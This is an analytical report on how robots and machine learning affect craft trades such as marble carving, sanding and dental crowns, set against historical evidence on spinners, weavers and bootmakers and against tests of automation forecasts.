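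Wiesler credits machine learning as well as geometry and optimisation, but the steps in this account are mostly geometry, so the system seems closer to a program that writes programs than to a robot that has learned from carvers. The first worker it replaces is the path programmer, whom Springut called highly specialised and expensive. Robots created that job, so a new task of the kind economists expect to offset displacement may not last long here.

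Robots came earlier to Carrara, the Italian town whose quarries supplied Michelangelo. Bloomberg reports that the first arrived in 2005 and that the town has about 30 of the roughly 100 worldwide. Euronews' *Ok computer* (2026) attributes the change in Carrara to artificial intelligence, but Cooper's *The Sculptor vs. The Robots* describes robots that follow software working from laser scans of a model, much the same method as in New York.

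Traditional Carrara workshops divide the work among specialists. One roughs out the block, leaving an inch or two of spare stone, another transfers measurements from the model to the marble, and others carve details such as foliage. Robots do the first two jobs and part of the detail carving. When Bubola visited the Carrara company Robotor in 2021 for *'We don't need another Michelangelo'*, a dozen young sculptors were refining the robots' statues. One of them, aged 23, expected robots to do this finishing work too within three or four years. Five years later, hand carvers still finish many of Monumental Labs' pieces, although Wiesler's stated goal is "zero humans in the loop" during manufacturing.

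Unpredictable stone also still causes problems for carving robots. Bubola reports that one of Robotor's robots dug a deep crack from the forehead to the knee of a reproduction of an ancient sculpture. In *Adaptive robotic stone carving*, Shaked, Bar-Sinai and Sprecher write that stonework is hard to automate, and skilled carvers remain in demand, because stone is unpredictable. Their method converts recordings of people working stone by hand into instructions for a robot that adapts as it carves. It covers surface finishing and detail, which people have so far continued to do themselves.

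### How much of a piece the robot does

Springut has said that a machine might do the first 95 percent of a statue. Giacomo Massari, co-founder of Robotor, told CBS News' *Could robots do the work of master marble sculptors?* that his robot was "99%" there. Times for particular pieces make these percentages easier to interpret. *This Startup Will Make a Marble Sculpture of Your Dog for $10,000* (Metz, 2024) describes the statue in the first row, which the payments company Stripe commissioned. The time for the bust is Springut's estimate, reported by the trade publisher ConstructConnect.

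| Piece | Entirely by hand | Robot | Hand finishing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-foot marble statue, New York | – | 10 days | 2 weeks | Metz |
| Architectural bust, New York | 1 to 2 months | about 2 days | about 2 days | ConstructConnect |
| Venus, Carrara | about 2 months | about 4 days | – | CBS News |
| Copy of Canova's *Psyche*, Carrara | 5 years | 270 hours | – | Bubola |

On the Stripe statue, the hand finishing took longer than the milling, so 95 percent cannot be the robot's share of the time. It could be the share of the carver's hours that the robot saves, since two days is 5 to 10 percent of the 20 to 40 working days the bust would take by hand. Springut's own example gives a smaller saving. He imagined a carver who spends a year on one large statue and would need only two months, about 17 percent of the year, after a machine had done the first 95 percent.

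The *Psyche* comparison favors the robot most, because Canova was making an original and the robot was copying it. A fairer comparison would be with a skilled copyist using power tools. Massari made a more modest claim to The Next Web (2023), that the robots take a tenth of the traditional time, not counting manual finishing.

### What happened to the carvers

In February 2026 Monumental Labs had two robots and 23 staff, including carvers, software engineers and support staff. Springut planned to have seven robot arms and 25 to 30 carvers, about four per robot, in a larger workshop in Brooklyn. He believed this would be more carvers than were then working in all of New York City. The company has advertised for part-time and hourly carvers as well as full-time ones, so 30 carvers could mean considerably fewer than 30 full-time jobs.

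Springut argues that the trade could grow if prices fell, because carved stone has become too expensive for ordinary buildings. He puts the cost of a massive Corinthian capital at $90,000 by hand and $30,000 with a robot and some hand carving. If the hand work falls to a sixth, as in his statue example, the trade must sell six times as many pieces to keep the same number of carvers busy. If the price falls to a third, this requires an elasticity of demand of ln 6 ÷ ln 3, or about 1.6. If the hand work falls to 5 percent, sales must rise twentyfold, which requires an elasticity of about 2.7. Both elasticities are rough because they combine the price of a capital with the hours for a statue.

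An elasticity that high is possible in a market that has almost disappeared, and Wiesler calls the company's work "de-extinction, not displacement". That description fits new buildings better than restorations, which make up many of the company's commissions, including work for Carnegie Hall and the Frick Collection. Somebody would probably have carved those pieces anyway, so some of the jobs at Monumental Labs may have replaced jobs at other workshops, though the growth of a single firm can't show whether they did.

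Carrara started with far more carvers. The American sculptor Richard Erdman, who has had work carved there since the late 1970s, told Cooper that robots had replaced about half of the town's carvers in two decades, and suspected that the number of workshops had fallen by a similar proportion. These are informed guesses, and Erdman is not hostile to the robots, which he uses himself. Other causes may have contributed. Bubola reports that fewer young people wanted such hard and dusty work, and that modern artists had largely turned away from marble, though Erdman thinks the robots themselves put young people off the trade.

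The two accounts may be consistent, since robots took over much of the work where there were many carvers, and a cheaper product created some new positions where hardly any were left. Neither account includes a count of carvers before and after.

It is also unclear how people will learn to carve. Springut compares his robot to the anonymous apprentice who blocked out marble for Bernini, and argues that trainees will improve faster if they start with the later stages. Lorenzo Calcinai, a sculptor at the Florence Cathedral workshop, told CBS News that "we risk forgetting how to work with our hands". Both could be right, since a carver may become an excellent finisher without being able to make a statue from a raw block. That matters when a robot can't do the job. Erdman had to return to hand carvers for a piece more than 16 feet tall because the starting block was too large for a robot. The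 carvers expected to spend eight to ten months on it.

### Sanding

Sanding is repetitive, but it is hard to program because curved parts differ in shape and surface and workers adjust the pressure by feel. Stojan (2026), in *The factory floor's last manual process gets an AI upgrade*, reports that at a recreational vehicle plant in northern Indiana, a curved fibreglass countertop that used to take an hour to finish by hand now leaves the line in six minutes. The article is by a contributor to Digital Journal, which attaches a notice that its contributors' opinions are their own. The tenfold gain in speed does not show how many sanders the plant still employs or what they now do.

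Other reported gains are smaller. Fabridor, a cabinetmaker in Quebec with about 100 employees, improved its sanding efficiency by 31 percent, according to its general manager, quoted in Robotics and Automation News (2025). If that means 31 percent more cabinets per hour, each one takes about 24 percent less time. The line had been running for only six weeks, and the quotation came from a launch announcement by Vention, which supplied the robot. *Reducing Sanding Time by 50%*, from the robot maker FANUC America, describes a customer, RC Industries, that halved its sanding time with a standard industrial arm. The three plants sand different things, so the range from 24 to 90 percent does not show that learning machines do better than programmed ones.

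Training time may matter more to workers than speed. *The World's First Dual-Arm Autonomous Robotic Sanding Cell* (AgriTechTomorrow, 2023), a supplier's announcement, reports that new staff at BetterWay Products needed one day of training to sand with a robotic system that programs itself for each part, compared with two months to sand by hand. By Autor and Thompson's reasoning, a job that takes a day to learn is open to many more people and should pay less. Some sanders may not regret losing the task, which is dusty and monotonous, but the skill they spent two months learning would no longer earn them anything.

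Cutting Tool Engineering, a trade magazine, gives the most specific account of what people still do, and its details are more believable because they include the machine's shortcomings. A robot from GrayMatter, the company behind the BetterWay system, sands putty unattended. On Invar, a hard-wearing nickel-iron alloy, someone has to change the sandpaper every 30 to 45 minutes because the automatic changer tends to pick up two or three of the coarse sheets at once. The worker can do other things between changes but has to stay on site.

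Only one of these accounts describes what happened to the sanders, and it also comes from a supplier. Vention reports that another customer, the Horizon Group, moved its skilled builders from sanding to more complex fabrication, though the firm does not track percentages. That outcome is plausible in a firm with more orders than its skilled staff can fill, but it would be harder to repeat in one that already has enough staff for its orders. Suppliers also have little reason to publish a customer's account of layoffs.

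### Dental crowns

Dental laboratories are unusual because their product is physical but its design is digital. Traditionally, a technician shapes a crown in wax on a plaster model of the patient's teeth, casts it in metal and builds up porcelain on top with a brush. In a digital laboratory, a scan replaces the plaster model, the technician designs the crown on a screen, and a milling machine cuts it from a ceramic block. Newer software trained on earlier crowns generates an initial shape, which the technician corrects.

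In dental laboratories, a learning machine proposes the shape of a crown and a programmed machine mills it. The design step suits learning because laboratories have many scans with matching crowns, and the dentist soon finds out whether a crown fits. Matching the colour and translucency of a front tooth still depends more on a technician's eye. A fall in the number of technicians would not by itself show that the software is replacing them, because laboratories also lose work to cheaper ones abroad and to dentists who mill crowns in their own surgeries.

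### Machines that were slow to sell

Robots have made less progress in sewing than in carving or sanding, partly because most sewing robots still handle only flat seams or need custom tooling. Cost is also a problem, because a clothing factory may change styles several times a year, and a robot may need new tooling each time when a human worker would not.

Low wages make robots harder to justify financially. Springut's robot arms cost $200,000 to $350,000 each and last six or seven years. The cheapest works out to about $29,000 a year before maintenance, which is reasonable compared with a carver who hopes to earn $100,000. In a factory that paid sewers $2,500 a year, the same arm would have to replace more than eleven of them to cover its purchase price. A sewing robot could be smaller and cheaper, but the difference in cost is large.

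Some bricklaying robots worked well enough to sell but found few buyers. Fortune (2024) reports that most of the earlier companies in the field tried to sell their robots to builders, who were often unwilling to pay hundreds of thousands of dollars for one machine. A builder who buys such a machine has to find enough suitable walls to keep it in use. Monumental Labs avoids this problem by keeping its robots and selling carved stone.

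Monumental, a newer Dutch bricklaying company unrelated to Monumental Labs, uses smaller robots in teams of three. One fetches bricks, another fetches mortar, and the third lays the bricks. They steer around obstacles with methods developed for self-driving cars. By July 2026 the company had more than 150 robots and was planning its first trials in the United States (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch Monumental raises $32m led by Khosla to put more bricklaying robots*). The earlier setbacks delayed bricklaying robots but did not end them, so the slow progress in sewing may not be permanent either.

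### Filming workers to train robots

Robots that learn from demonstration need recordings of people at work, and some companies now collect these recordings in factories. IBTimes UK's *Indian Factory Workers Wear GoPros to Train AI Robots* (2026) describes workers who wear small video cameras and other recording devices while they fold and pack textiles. Some are paid to record their work. Others said nobody had told them the footage would train machines.

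A worn camera captures roughly what the worker sees, including the hands, the cloth and the order of the movements. It does not record touch, which may be why the reported tasks are folding and packing rather than setting sleeves. Pressure sensors in gloves would make the recordings more useful for sewing and more valuable to whoever owns them.

Payment for filming is a poor substitute for a wage if the robots learn to do the work. Workers can sell their labour again each day, but a company can use one recording to train any number of robots. Workers who do not know what the footage is for cannot ask for a price that reflects its use. Knowing may not be enough either, because an employee who refuses a supervisor's request to wear a camera risks losing more than the fee.

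Skilled workers have long had some protection because they could not fully explain what they did, so an employer who wanted the skill had to keep employing someone who had it. Filming weakens that protection because it requires no explanation from the worker. The recordings reported so far show simple handling. A tailor or carver whose living depends on a rare skill would lose much more by agreeing to be filmed.

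## What happened to artisans when earlier crafts were mechanised

Accounts from today's workshops cover a few firms for a few years, and many come from people with something to sell. Historical records let researchers follow whole trades from the first machine to the last hand workers. The machines in these records were spinning frames, power looms and stitching machines. They did not learn, they were cruder than the computer-controlled machine tools that came later, and nearly all needed a person to tend them.

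Artisans who competed with machines fared very differently from one trade to another. English bootmakers mostly kept their trade. Handloom weavers kept working for years while their pay collapsed. Hand spinning, which had provided income for about 700,000 people in Britain, nearly all of them women, disappeared within a few decades.

### The same goods made by hand and by machine

In the early 1890s the US Congress ordered the Commissioner of Labor to compare hand and machine production. The resulting Hand and Machine Labor Study of 1899 describes the making of 672 precisely specified batches of goods, such as 100 pairs of men's medium-grade lace shoes. The commissioner's agents started with modern factories, where they listed each operation in order, with the worker's job title and the time taken. Then they looked for people who made the same article in the old way. About a quarter of the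 hand records came from rural workshops still in business. For the rest, the agents had to find people who had once done the work, and one record describes methods from 1813. The staff then matched the operations in the two lists, pairing the cutting of sock linings in a workshop, for example, with the same step in a factory.

In *De-skilling*, Atack, Margo and Rhode analysed 4,398 of these matched operations from 550 products, leaving out operations that existed under only one method. On average, factory workers took 17 percent as long as hand workers to do the same operation. Powered machinery explains only a quarter to a third of that saving, partly because about half of the factory operations used no power.

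To measure deskilling, the three economists sorted 1,703 job titles by skill. Skilled manual workers needed long training or an apprenticeship, while operatives needed little or no training. The economists counted an operation as deskilled if operatives and labourers did a larger share of it in the factory than in the workshop. About 36 percent of operations were deskilled by this measure. In most of these, amounting to 30 percent of all operations, less skilled workers went from doing none of the work to doing all of it. Skilled manual workers' share of the time fell from 43 percent in the average hand operation to 12 percent in the average factory operation.

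Some of this deskilling results from how the economists classified workers. They counted a shoemaker who worked alone as skilled at every step, including easy ones such as marking or trimming. When a factory gave these steps to an operative, this counted as deskilling, although the steps had never needed a shoemaker's training. The agents also compared the most advanced factories with the most old-fashioned workshops, so the figures probably overstate deskilling in manufacturing as a whole.

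### Verbs as a test of what power could do

Factory owners installed steam power where they expected it to be profitable. A simple comparison of powered and unpowered operations can therefore mislead, because the two may have differed in other ways that also affected who did the work. Atack and colleagues needed an instrumental variable, something that made power more likely but did not otherwise influence the choice of worker. They built one from the verbs at the start of each hand operation's description.

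A member of the team who knew the history of technology received only a list of these verbs, without the study itself. The expert sorted them by whether anyone in the world could have mechanised that kind of work by the end of the nineteenth century. These were the most common verbs in each group:

| Mechanisation feasible | Mechanisation infeasible or unlikely |
|---|---|
| Cutting | Making |
| Sewing | Overseeing |
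| Smoothing | Putting |
| Stitching | Finishing |
| Conveying | Marking |

Operations with a verb from the left-hand column were about 32 percentage points more likely to use power, after allowing for differences between products. Atack and colleagues describe the mechanisable activities as repetitive and the others as dependent on human judgement, so this difference supports the old view that machines take repetitive work first.

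An operation could also count as mechanised on this list when a machine did only a small part of it. Sewing is on the feasible side, although robots still struggle with most seams today. The nineteenth-century sewing machine formed the stitch, while a person guided the material by touch. The machine therefore replaced part of the skill in sewing, and an operator could learn the rest faster than hand stitching.

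Using the verbs, Atack and colleagues estimated that power made an operation about 10 percentage points more likely to be deskilled. About 55 percent of factory operations used power, so its share of all deskilling was

0.101 × 0.553 ÷ 0.357 ≈ 0.16

or 16 percent. The margin of error on the first number puts the plausible range at roughly 4 to 27 percent. The true figure could be lower still if the verbs influenced the choice of worker in some other way. Cutting and stitching are repetitive, for instance, and an owner can easily give a repetitive step to a cheaper worker even without a machine.

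Division of labour mattered more. The average hand worker did almost half of the operations needed to make a product, while the average factory worker did 9 percent. In the economists' statistical model, this difference accounts for about 46 percent of the deskilling, and power's share drops to 8 percent. They do not claim that the 46 percent is a causal effect, because they had no equivalent of the verbs for division of labour. But machinery alone can't easily explain the pattern, since skilled workers' share also fell from 42 to 18 percent in factory operations that used no power. Larger markets probably drove much of the change. The typical factory batch was about 15 times the size of the workshop's, which made it worthwhile to employ one person for a single step.

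### English bootmakers

The American study records what kind of worker did each operation, but not what became of the artisans. The English census makes it possible to trace what happened to bootmakers, who numbered about 220,000 in 1851, or roughly one worker in thirty. Sewing machines adapted to boot leather arrived in the late 1850s, after organised workers had blocked them in 1855. According to the newsletter Platypus Economics, workers using the new technology could produce more than four times as much as hand workers, and in at least one district thousands went on strike for over a year to stop it.

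In 1911 the trade still employed about 213,000 people. Vipond (2024), in *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain*, used software to identify each person's tasks from the job descriptions in the census, and found that the work had changed almost completely even though total employment was steady. About 152,000 artisan jobs disappeared and 144,000 new jobs appeared. Every county lost artisan jobs, while the new jobs were concentrated in Leicestershire and Northamptonshire.

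Vipond then linked the records of the same people from one census to the next. Established bootmakers, particularly men, rarely lost their place in the trade. The artisan jobs disappeared because young men increasingly chose other work, a clear historical case of entry decline. Vipond argues that factories spread slowly enough to leave some demand for the old skills, which the older men met. England's population also roughly doubled over these sixty years, so many more people needed shoes.

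Women did less well. Binders, who stitched the uppers by hand, disappeared faster than almost any other group of bootmakers, and nearly every county lost 90 percent of its binders. Vipond (2020), in *Technological Unemployment in Victorian Britain*, estimated from preliminary results that about 30,000 women in the trade suffered technological unemployment. Most workers in the new occupation of sewing machinist were also women, but a binder would usually have had to move to one of two counties to become one. Cordwainers, who were mostly men, probably lost their place to specialisation rather than to any particular machine, which agrees with the American evidence on division of labour.

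Artisans could stay in their trade and still earn less. The census recorded occupations but not earnings, so an elderly cordwainer who had spent twenty years competing with factory boots on price would appear in it as someone machines never displaced.

### The same trade in the United States

Evidence on wealth shows much worse outcomes for American shoemakers. *Technological Disruption in the 19th Century United States* (Cockriel, 2024) studies the McKay stitcher, which factories first used in 1861 to sew soles to uppers. A less skilled worker using the machine could sew soles 60 times as fast as a traditional shoemaker. The patent's owner leased the machines for a royalty on each pair, and by 1870 only 15 counties had them. Shoemakers elsewhere still faced competition from factory shoes shipped by rail.

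Cockriel compared shoemakers in places where machine-made shoes were cheap to deliver with shoemakers in more isolated places, and compared both with other craftsmen in the same counties. Americans changed jobs often, and even in the least exposed counties about 54 percent of shoemakers left the occupation within ten years. In the most exposed counties, almost 70 percent did. Among shoemakers with enough property to be recorded, those in highly exposed counties had 16 percent less in 1870, a loss equal to 1.3 years' wages. In the counties that used the machine, 19 percent of shoemakers had by 1870 moved into shoe factories, where they earned less. Exposure did not make shoemakers more likely to migrate.

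Shoemakers' children also lost out. Before the stitcher, 29 percent of shoemakers' children who reported an occupation were shoemakers themselves ten years later, and in the following decade 15 percent were. In the exposed counties, they entered lower-paid work rather than other skilled trades and were less likely to stay in education, and many were still in lower-paid work in 1900. A decline in entry may therefore spare older workers but harm the young people who would have succeeded them. Some of the gains went to others, since newcomers to the shoe industry after 1861 had poorer and less literate fathers than earlier entrants.

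The Civil War began the year the stitcher was first used in production, and shoemakers in exposed counties had already been leaving at a higher rate in the 1850s. Cockriel attributes the earlier departures to Massachusetts, where shops had already divided up the work. The main findings hold after adjusting for falling transport costs from Boston, and the comparison with other craftsmen removes much of the war's effect. It is less certain that the estimates separate the stitcher's effect from that of other changes in shoe factories at the time.

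Mechanisation made shoes cheaper, but demand did not at first grow enough to prevent job losses. In Massachusetts, the centre of the American industry, output rose 93 percent between 1860 and 1870 while employment fell 25 percent. Each pair took about 61 percent less labour by 1870, so output would have had to reach more than two and a half times its 1860 level to keep everyone at work. Nationally, employment in boots and shoes fell from 123,000 to 87,000 in that decade and recovered to 115,000 by 1880, though largely with different workers.

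### Hand spinners

Spinning by hand needed dexterity, because the spinner had to draw out and twist the fibres evenly while the wheel turned. Women did it at home for low pay, around farm work and housework. In *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, Schneider estimates that spinning employed about 8 percent of Britain's population in 1770. Machines powered by water, and later by steam, took over cotton spinning first and then wool and flax. Output per worker rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830.

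Demand for yarn could not grow nearly that fast. By 1851 less than 1 percent of the population worked in the textile factory jobs that the new machines created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Schneider calculates that about 7.5 percent of the population would have had to find other work.

No national unemployment figures exist for the period, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources, including a government survey of parishes in 1834. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 34 percent reported little or irregular work for women, and 14 percent reported none. Around 1770 the writer Arthur Young had toured England and noted what work women did. In the places covered by both Young and the survey, women had regular work almost everywhere when Young visited, and more than 40 percent of the places had spinning. By the 1830s none reported any spinning, and half had little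 or irregular work for women.

Farms were also cutting labour in the same years, so the spinning machines cannot have caused all of this. The 1834 survey was about the causes of poverty, which may have led parishes to emphasise lost work. But some parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked. This is also evidence against the view, which Schneider attributes to some scholars, that women left paid work because they preferred to be at home.

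*Stranded spinsters* (Humphries and Schneider, 2018) is about why hand spinners did not simply move to the factories. Factory spinning in the 1790s paid roughly twice what hand spinning had, but there were far fewer jobs, and the mills stood beside fast rivers in places such as the Peak District. A farm labourer's wife in Suffolk could not move there without her husband, and the mills had few jobs for men. Many mill owners recruited orphans from workhouses instead. Families that lost a spinner's earnings came to depend on a man's wage, which had not risen to compensate, and many needed poor relief.

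### Handloom weavers

Cheap machine-spun yarn at first created a boom for handloom weavers. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, counts about 37,000 handloom weavers of cotton in 1780 and 240,000 in 1820. Because their skill was scarce, from 1793 to 1817 they earned on average 93 percent more than they would have if their earnings had kept their old ratio to those of building labourers.

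Those high earnings made it worthwhile to develop a replacement. The first commercially successful power loom, patented in 1802, averaged 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, while a good hand weaver averaged 65. It could still compete because factories could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day, women operated it for lower pay, and a machine that prepared the yarn beforehand let one weaver with an assistant mind two looms. Allen calculates that if weavers had earned only their earlier relative pay, a power loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute to undercut them, a speed that designers took many more years to reach. The history of linen weaving in Ulster fits this argument. Weavers there earned so little that manufacturers kept using handlooms in the 1840s, when British cotton had almost entirely switched to power. They switched after the famine had reduced the population and wages had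 risen.

The Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026), from MIT, dates the spread of the power loom to 1800–1820. Allen's figures put most of the spread later, with power looms weaving about 5 percent of Britain's cotton cloth around 1815 and 95 percent around 1845.

Weavers' pay collapsed in the 1820s, about a decade before their numbers fell. Manufacturers paid them by the piece, so their income was whatever remained of the price of the cloth after other costs:

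weekly income = (price of a piece − yarn − manufacturer's costs and profit) × pieces woven per week

A good weaver made about 2.1 pieces of standard printing cloth a week, and in the boom each piece sold for about 300 pence. Allen estimates that the weaver's whole premium would vanish at 245 pence. That 18 percent fall in price would cut weekly earnings by about 116 pence, or roughly half, because the costs of yarn and of running the business would not fall with it. Once factories set the price, hand weavers could keep working only by accepting what was left. Overcrowding probably made matters worse, since the trade had grown more than sixfold in forty years.

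### What separated the milder cases from the harsher ones

| Trade | Main period of change | Where the new jobs were | Who took them | Outcome for existing workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English bootmakers | 1858 to 1911 | Nearly half in two counties | Factory workers, including many women at sewing machines | Men mostly stayed, many women lost work |
| American shoemakers | 1861 to 1880 | A few counties, mainly in the Northeast | Younger people from poorer families | More left the trade, with less property |
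| Hand spinners | 1770s to 1830s | Factory districts | Men, women and children, with men and boys in the majority by 1851 | Widespread loss of work and income |
| Handloom weavers | 1815 to 1845 | Weaving mills, mostly in the same northern textile districts | Mostly women | Pay fell first, then jobs |

The speed of mechanisation clearly mattered. A bootmaker who was 30 when the sewing machine arrived could retire before factories had finished replacing hand work, whereas American shoemakers faced cheap factory soles within ten years. But hand spinning took about as long to disappear as artisan bootmaking, and it was one of the harshest cases. The size of the productivity gain in spinning seems to have mattered more than the number of years. If one worker does the work of four, lower prices and a growing population might keep the trade the same size, but demand for yarn was not going to grow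 a hundredfold.

Other work was also easier to find in some periods than in others. Real wages in Britain were largely flat from the late eighteenth century into the 1820s, according to the Stone Center, and began to rise around the 1840s, according to Allen. The young men who avoided bootmaking after 1858 were therefore choosing among jobs with rising pay, whereas spinners had earlier looked for work in a stagnant economy in which farms needed fewer women.

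In spinning and bootmaking, the new jobs appeared far from most of the old ones, which helps explain why spinners and shoemakers seldom got them. English bootmakers still did fairly well, because enough of the old work remained where they lived that they did not have to move. Handloom weavers fared badly even though power looms spread through the same northern textile districts where many of them lived, so distance from the new jobs does not separate the mild cases from the harsh ones. The bigger obstacle for weavers was that the mills preferred women, who worked for less.

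Outcomes depended on age as well as place. Hobijn and Kaplan (2024) followed American workers through linked censuses in the late nineteenth century and found that older workers were more likely to switch to unskilled physical labour, while younger workers led the move into growing occupations. A trade that has just expanded is harder to shrink painlessly through retirement when a machine arrives. Many of the weavers of 1820, for example, must have joined during the boom and had decades of work ahead of them.

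Women bore more of the losses in spinning and bootmaking, and their losses are harder to see. Schneider points out that few women had a single occupation, so losing spinning meant fewer weeks of work in the year rather than dismissal. Handloom weavers have long been the standard example of artisans ruined by machines, but there were far more spinners. These trades are not representative, because historians tend to study the ones that machines transformed. Schneider notes that most new technologies have not caused as much disruption as mechanised spinning did.

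The way employers organised work could also change a machine's effect on a craft. Bespoke tailors in England adopted the sewing machine in the 1860s and used it in their own workshops to increase their output, which was a very different result from the one binders experienced. *Organizational Practices and Technology Adoption* (Kastis and Vipond, 2024) links later adoption in the trade to the new ways of working that came with Jewish tailors who had fled the Russian Empire.

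### How far the history applies to machines that learn

Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, argue that the first industrial revolution may be the best precedent for AI because of its scale, though they acknowledge that its machines replaced muscle and dexterity, whereas AI developers aim to replace thinking. The more important difference for craft workers may be how the machines reach the workplace. A boot manufacturer needed a building, an engine and trained operators. An illustrator's client needs only a subscription to an image generator, and can start using it the same day. The slow spread of machinery that protected older bootmakers is therefore a poor guide to illustration and translation, but a better one to carving and cabinetmaking, where a robot arm can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and each workshop has to set one up for its own products.

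The weavers' experience may apply more directly to digital crafts. Many translators and illustrators are paid per word or per picture, and machines can push those rates down. Someone who sells finished pictures and pays for software and advertising is in much the same position as the weavers, because those costs do not fall with the price. Humphries and Schneider compare hand spinners, who had work only when a dealer brought them fibre, to people on zero-hours contracts today. Freelance illustrators who wait for commissions are in a similar position to the spinners.

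Power looms also show that a machine can displace people even when it is slower than they are. Robots that take several minutes to fold a shirt could do the same if they worked through the night and needed little supervision. Whether using them is profitable depends on wages, as it did for power looms in Ulster.

The growth in factory jobs is probably the part of this history that applies least to learning machines. Atack and colleagues note that every nineteenth-century machine needed an operator, so the loss of a skilled job usually came with a less skilled one. Partly for that reason, bootmaking gained almost as many machinists, riveters, clerks and foremen as it lost artisans. Learning machines would create far fewer such jobs if one person could supervise ten robots, or if they could make images unsupervised.

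Generative AI may even reverse the division of labour in digital crafts. Factories deskilled work by splitting it into steps and giving each worker only one. Generative AI can let one person write the text, make the pictures and lay out the page, which used to be three people's work. That person would need broader judgement than a factory worker, and the specialists whose steps the machine took over would lose work even though nobody had split their craft into simpler tasks.

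## How forecasts compare with employment statistics

Frey and Osborne published their probabilities in 2013, and the OECD's estimates rest on a survey from 2012, so both can now be compared with about a decade of employment data. On average, employment has grown more slowly in the occupations that forecasters thought riskier. But the relationship is weak, and the forecasts have been a poor guide to individual crafts. The number of roofers and cement masons, who are near the top of Frey and Osborne's list, has risen slightly since 2019, while the number of translators, who are much lower on the list, has fallen.

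Most of these comparisons concern programmed automation, because before 2024 few workshops had robots that learn, and most of the data end in that year or earlier. The last two years of data overlap with the spread of generative AI only for work with words and images.

The forecasters estimated what machines could do, not how many people would have jobs, so a fair test is whether occupations rated at high risk of automation did worse than those rated at low risk. None of the high-risk occupations disappeared, but that does not show whether the forecasts were right.

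### Twenty-one countries between 2012 and 2019

The broadest comparison is in the OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), which summarises work by the economists Georgieff and Milanez. They ranked 38 occupational groups by Nedelkoska and Quintini's estimates of the share of jobs at high risk. Between 2012 and 2019, employment grew by 6 percent on average in the riskier half of the groups and by 18 percent in the safer half.

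Much of that gap comes from fast growth in low-risk occupations. Employment of information technology professionals rose by 51 percent, for example, while only a handful of occupational groups shrank. Firms wanted more software and would have hired programmers whether or not machines could do work such as welding. The 12-point gap therefore reflects both the effect of machines on high-risk occupations and a shift in what people and firms were buying.

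The five craft groups in the data all had above-average automation risk and below-average employment growth, which fits the forecast, but the order among them fits less well. Employment fell among handicraft and printing workers and among metal and machinery workers, and rose among building trades workers. It also rose in the group that contains woodworkers, garment workers, butchers and bakers, although that group had a higher estimated risk than either of the two that shrank. Within that group, a rise in the number of bakers could hide a fall in the number of tailors.

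The least accurate forecast was for food preparation assistants, a group outside the crafts. Half of their jobs were forecast to be at high risk of automation, the largest share of any group, but their employment grew faster than that of every other group except information technology professionals.

Georgieff and Milanez also looked for losses that headcounts would miss. They found that for every additional 10 percentage points of automation risk, workers' age-adjusted tenure with their current employer fell by the equivalent of about one month over the seven years, and by more for older workers. The effect is small, but its direction is consistent with displacement.

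Unlike high-risk occupations, countries with more jobs at risk in 2012 did not have slower employment growth afterwards, and their productivity seems to have grown faster. The OECD suggests that automation lowered prices and so raised demand, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the productivity effect. Higher demand would help a country's workers as a group but not necessarily a printer, because the extra jobs could be in restaurants.

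### Frey and Osborne's probabilities against five years of US data

Coelli and Borland asked whether Frey and Osborne's probabilities add anything to the older method of sorting jobs into routine and nonroutine. They compared the probabilities with the percentage change in employment between 2013 and 2018 in 701 US occupations, giving larger occupations more weight. Taken alone, the probabilities did predict something. The best-fitting line was

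growth over five years = 13.0 − 6.6 × P

where P is the computerisation probability and growth is in percent. A cabinetmaker's 0.92 gives a predicted growth of 6.9 percent and a fashion designer's 0.021 gives 12.9 percent. The line accounts for only 2.4 percent of the variation between occupations, so it would be of almost no use to a cabinetmaker wondering about the next five years. Occupations above the 0.7 cut-off, the ones in the famous 47 percent, grew by about 7.4 percent on average.

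Coelli and Borland then added four categories to the calculation: routine mental, routine manual, nonroutine mental and nonroutine manual work. The coefficient on P shrank from 6.6 points to 2.7, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Routine mental jobs, mostly in offices and sales, grew by about 1 percent, while jobs in the other three categories grew by 11 or 12 percent. Frey and Osborne's probabilities had helped predict job growth mainly because they were high for clerks.

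Employment in routine manual work, the category that covers factory production, did not lag, although by the argument Autor and colleagues made in 2003 it should have. But the category also includes bus drivers, couriers and delivery drivers, and online shopping created a lot of parcel delivery work. The category's healthy growth is therefore weak evidence about sheet metal workers, who are also counted in it.

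Dexterity gave some protection. Coelli and Borland sorted occupations into thirds by how much they required nimble hands and work in awkward positions. Employment in the lowest third grew 6.3 percentage points less than in the middle third. The highest third also grew 2.7 points less than the middle, but that difference could easily be due to chance. So Frey and Osborne may have been right to name dexterity as an obstacle to automation, even though their classifier gave occupations that require it higher probabilities of being automated.

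Five years is a short test of a forecast that covered "perhaps a decade or two", but the results were much the same over 2010 to 2018.

### Welders, translators and other standard examples

Michael Handel's *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation* (2022), published by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, tracks employment from 1999 in 27 occupations that writers on automation often cite. If AI and newer robots were speeding up job losses, these occupations should have done worse after 2008 than before. Their combined employment grew by 8.5 percent between 1999 and 2009 and by 7.5 percent between 2008 and 2018, when total employment was also growing more slowly.

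Of the occupations in the set, welding is the closest to a manual craft. The number of welders fell by 16.6 percent between 1999 and 2009, from 479,000 to 399,000, and then by only 0.9 percent between 2008 and 2018. In the first period, US factories cut about a third of their jobs, partly because of imports, and the period ended in a deep recession. It is therefore hard to attribute the welders' losses to machines. Welding robots were already common in car plants by then, but they followed written programs, and the losses came too early to have been caused by machines that learn.

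Contrary to what many people expected, the number of translators tripled between 1999 and 2009 and rose by 49 percent between 2008 and 2018, while free machine translation was spreading online. One would expect this growth if demand for translation was rising quickly and machine output was too poor to publish unedited, but neither condition is permanent.

Handel also calculated how unusual a collapse in employment would be. An occupation that shrinks by about 25 percent per decade loses 44 percent of its jobs in twenty years, close to what a literal reading of the 47 percent figure implies for the whole workforce. Between 1999 and 2018, about 15 percent of occupations shrank that fast, and they held 9 percent of the jobs.

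Employment rises and falls more sharply in small occupations than in large ones. Many crafts are small, so for a craft to lose a quarter of its workers in ten years is bad but not extraordinary. Among occupations with fewer than 50,000 jobs, 13 percent of the jobs were in occupations that declined that steeply, compared with 5 percent among occupations with more than 250,000.

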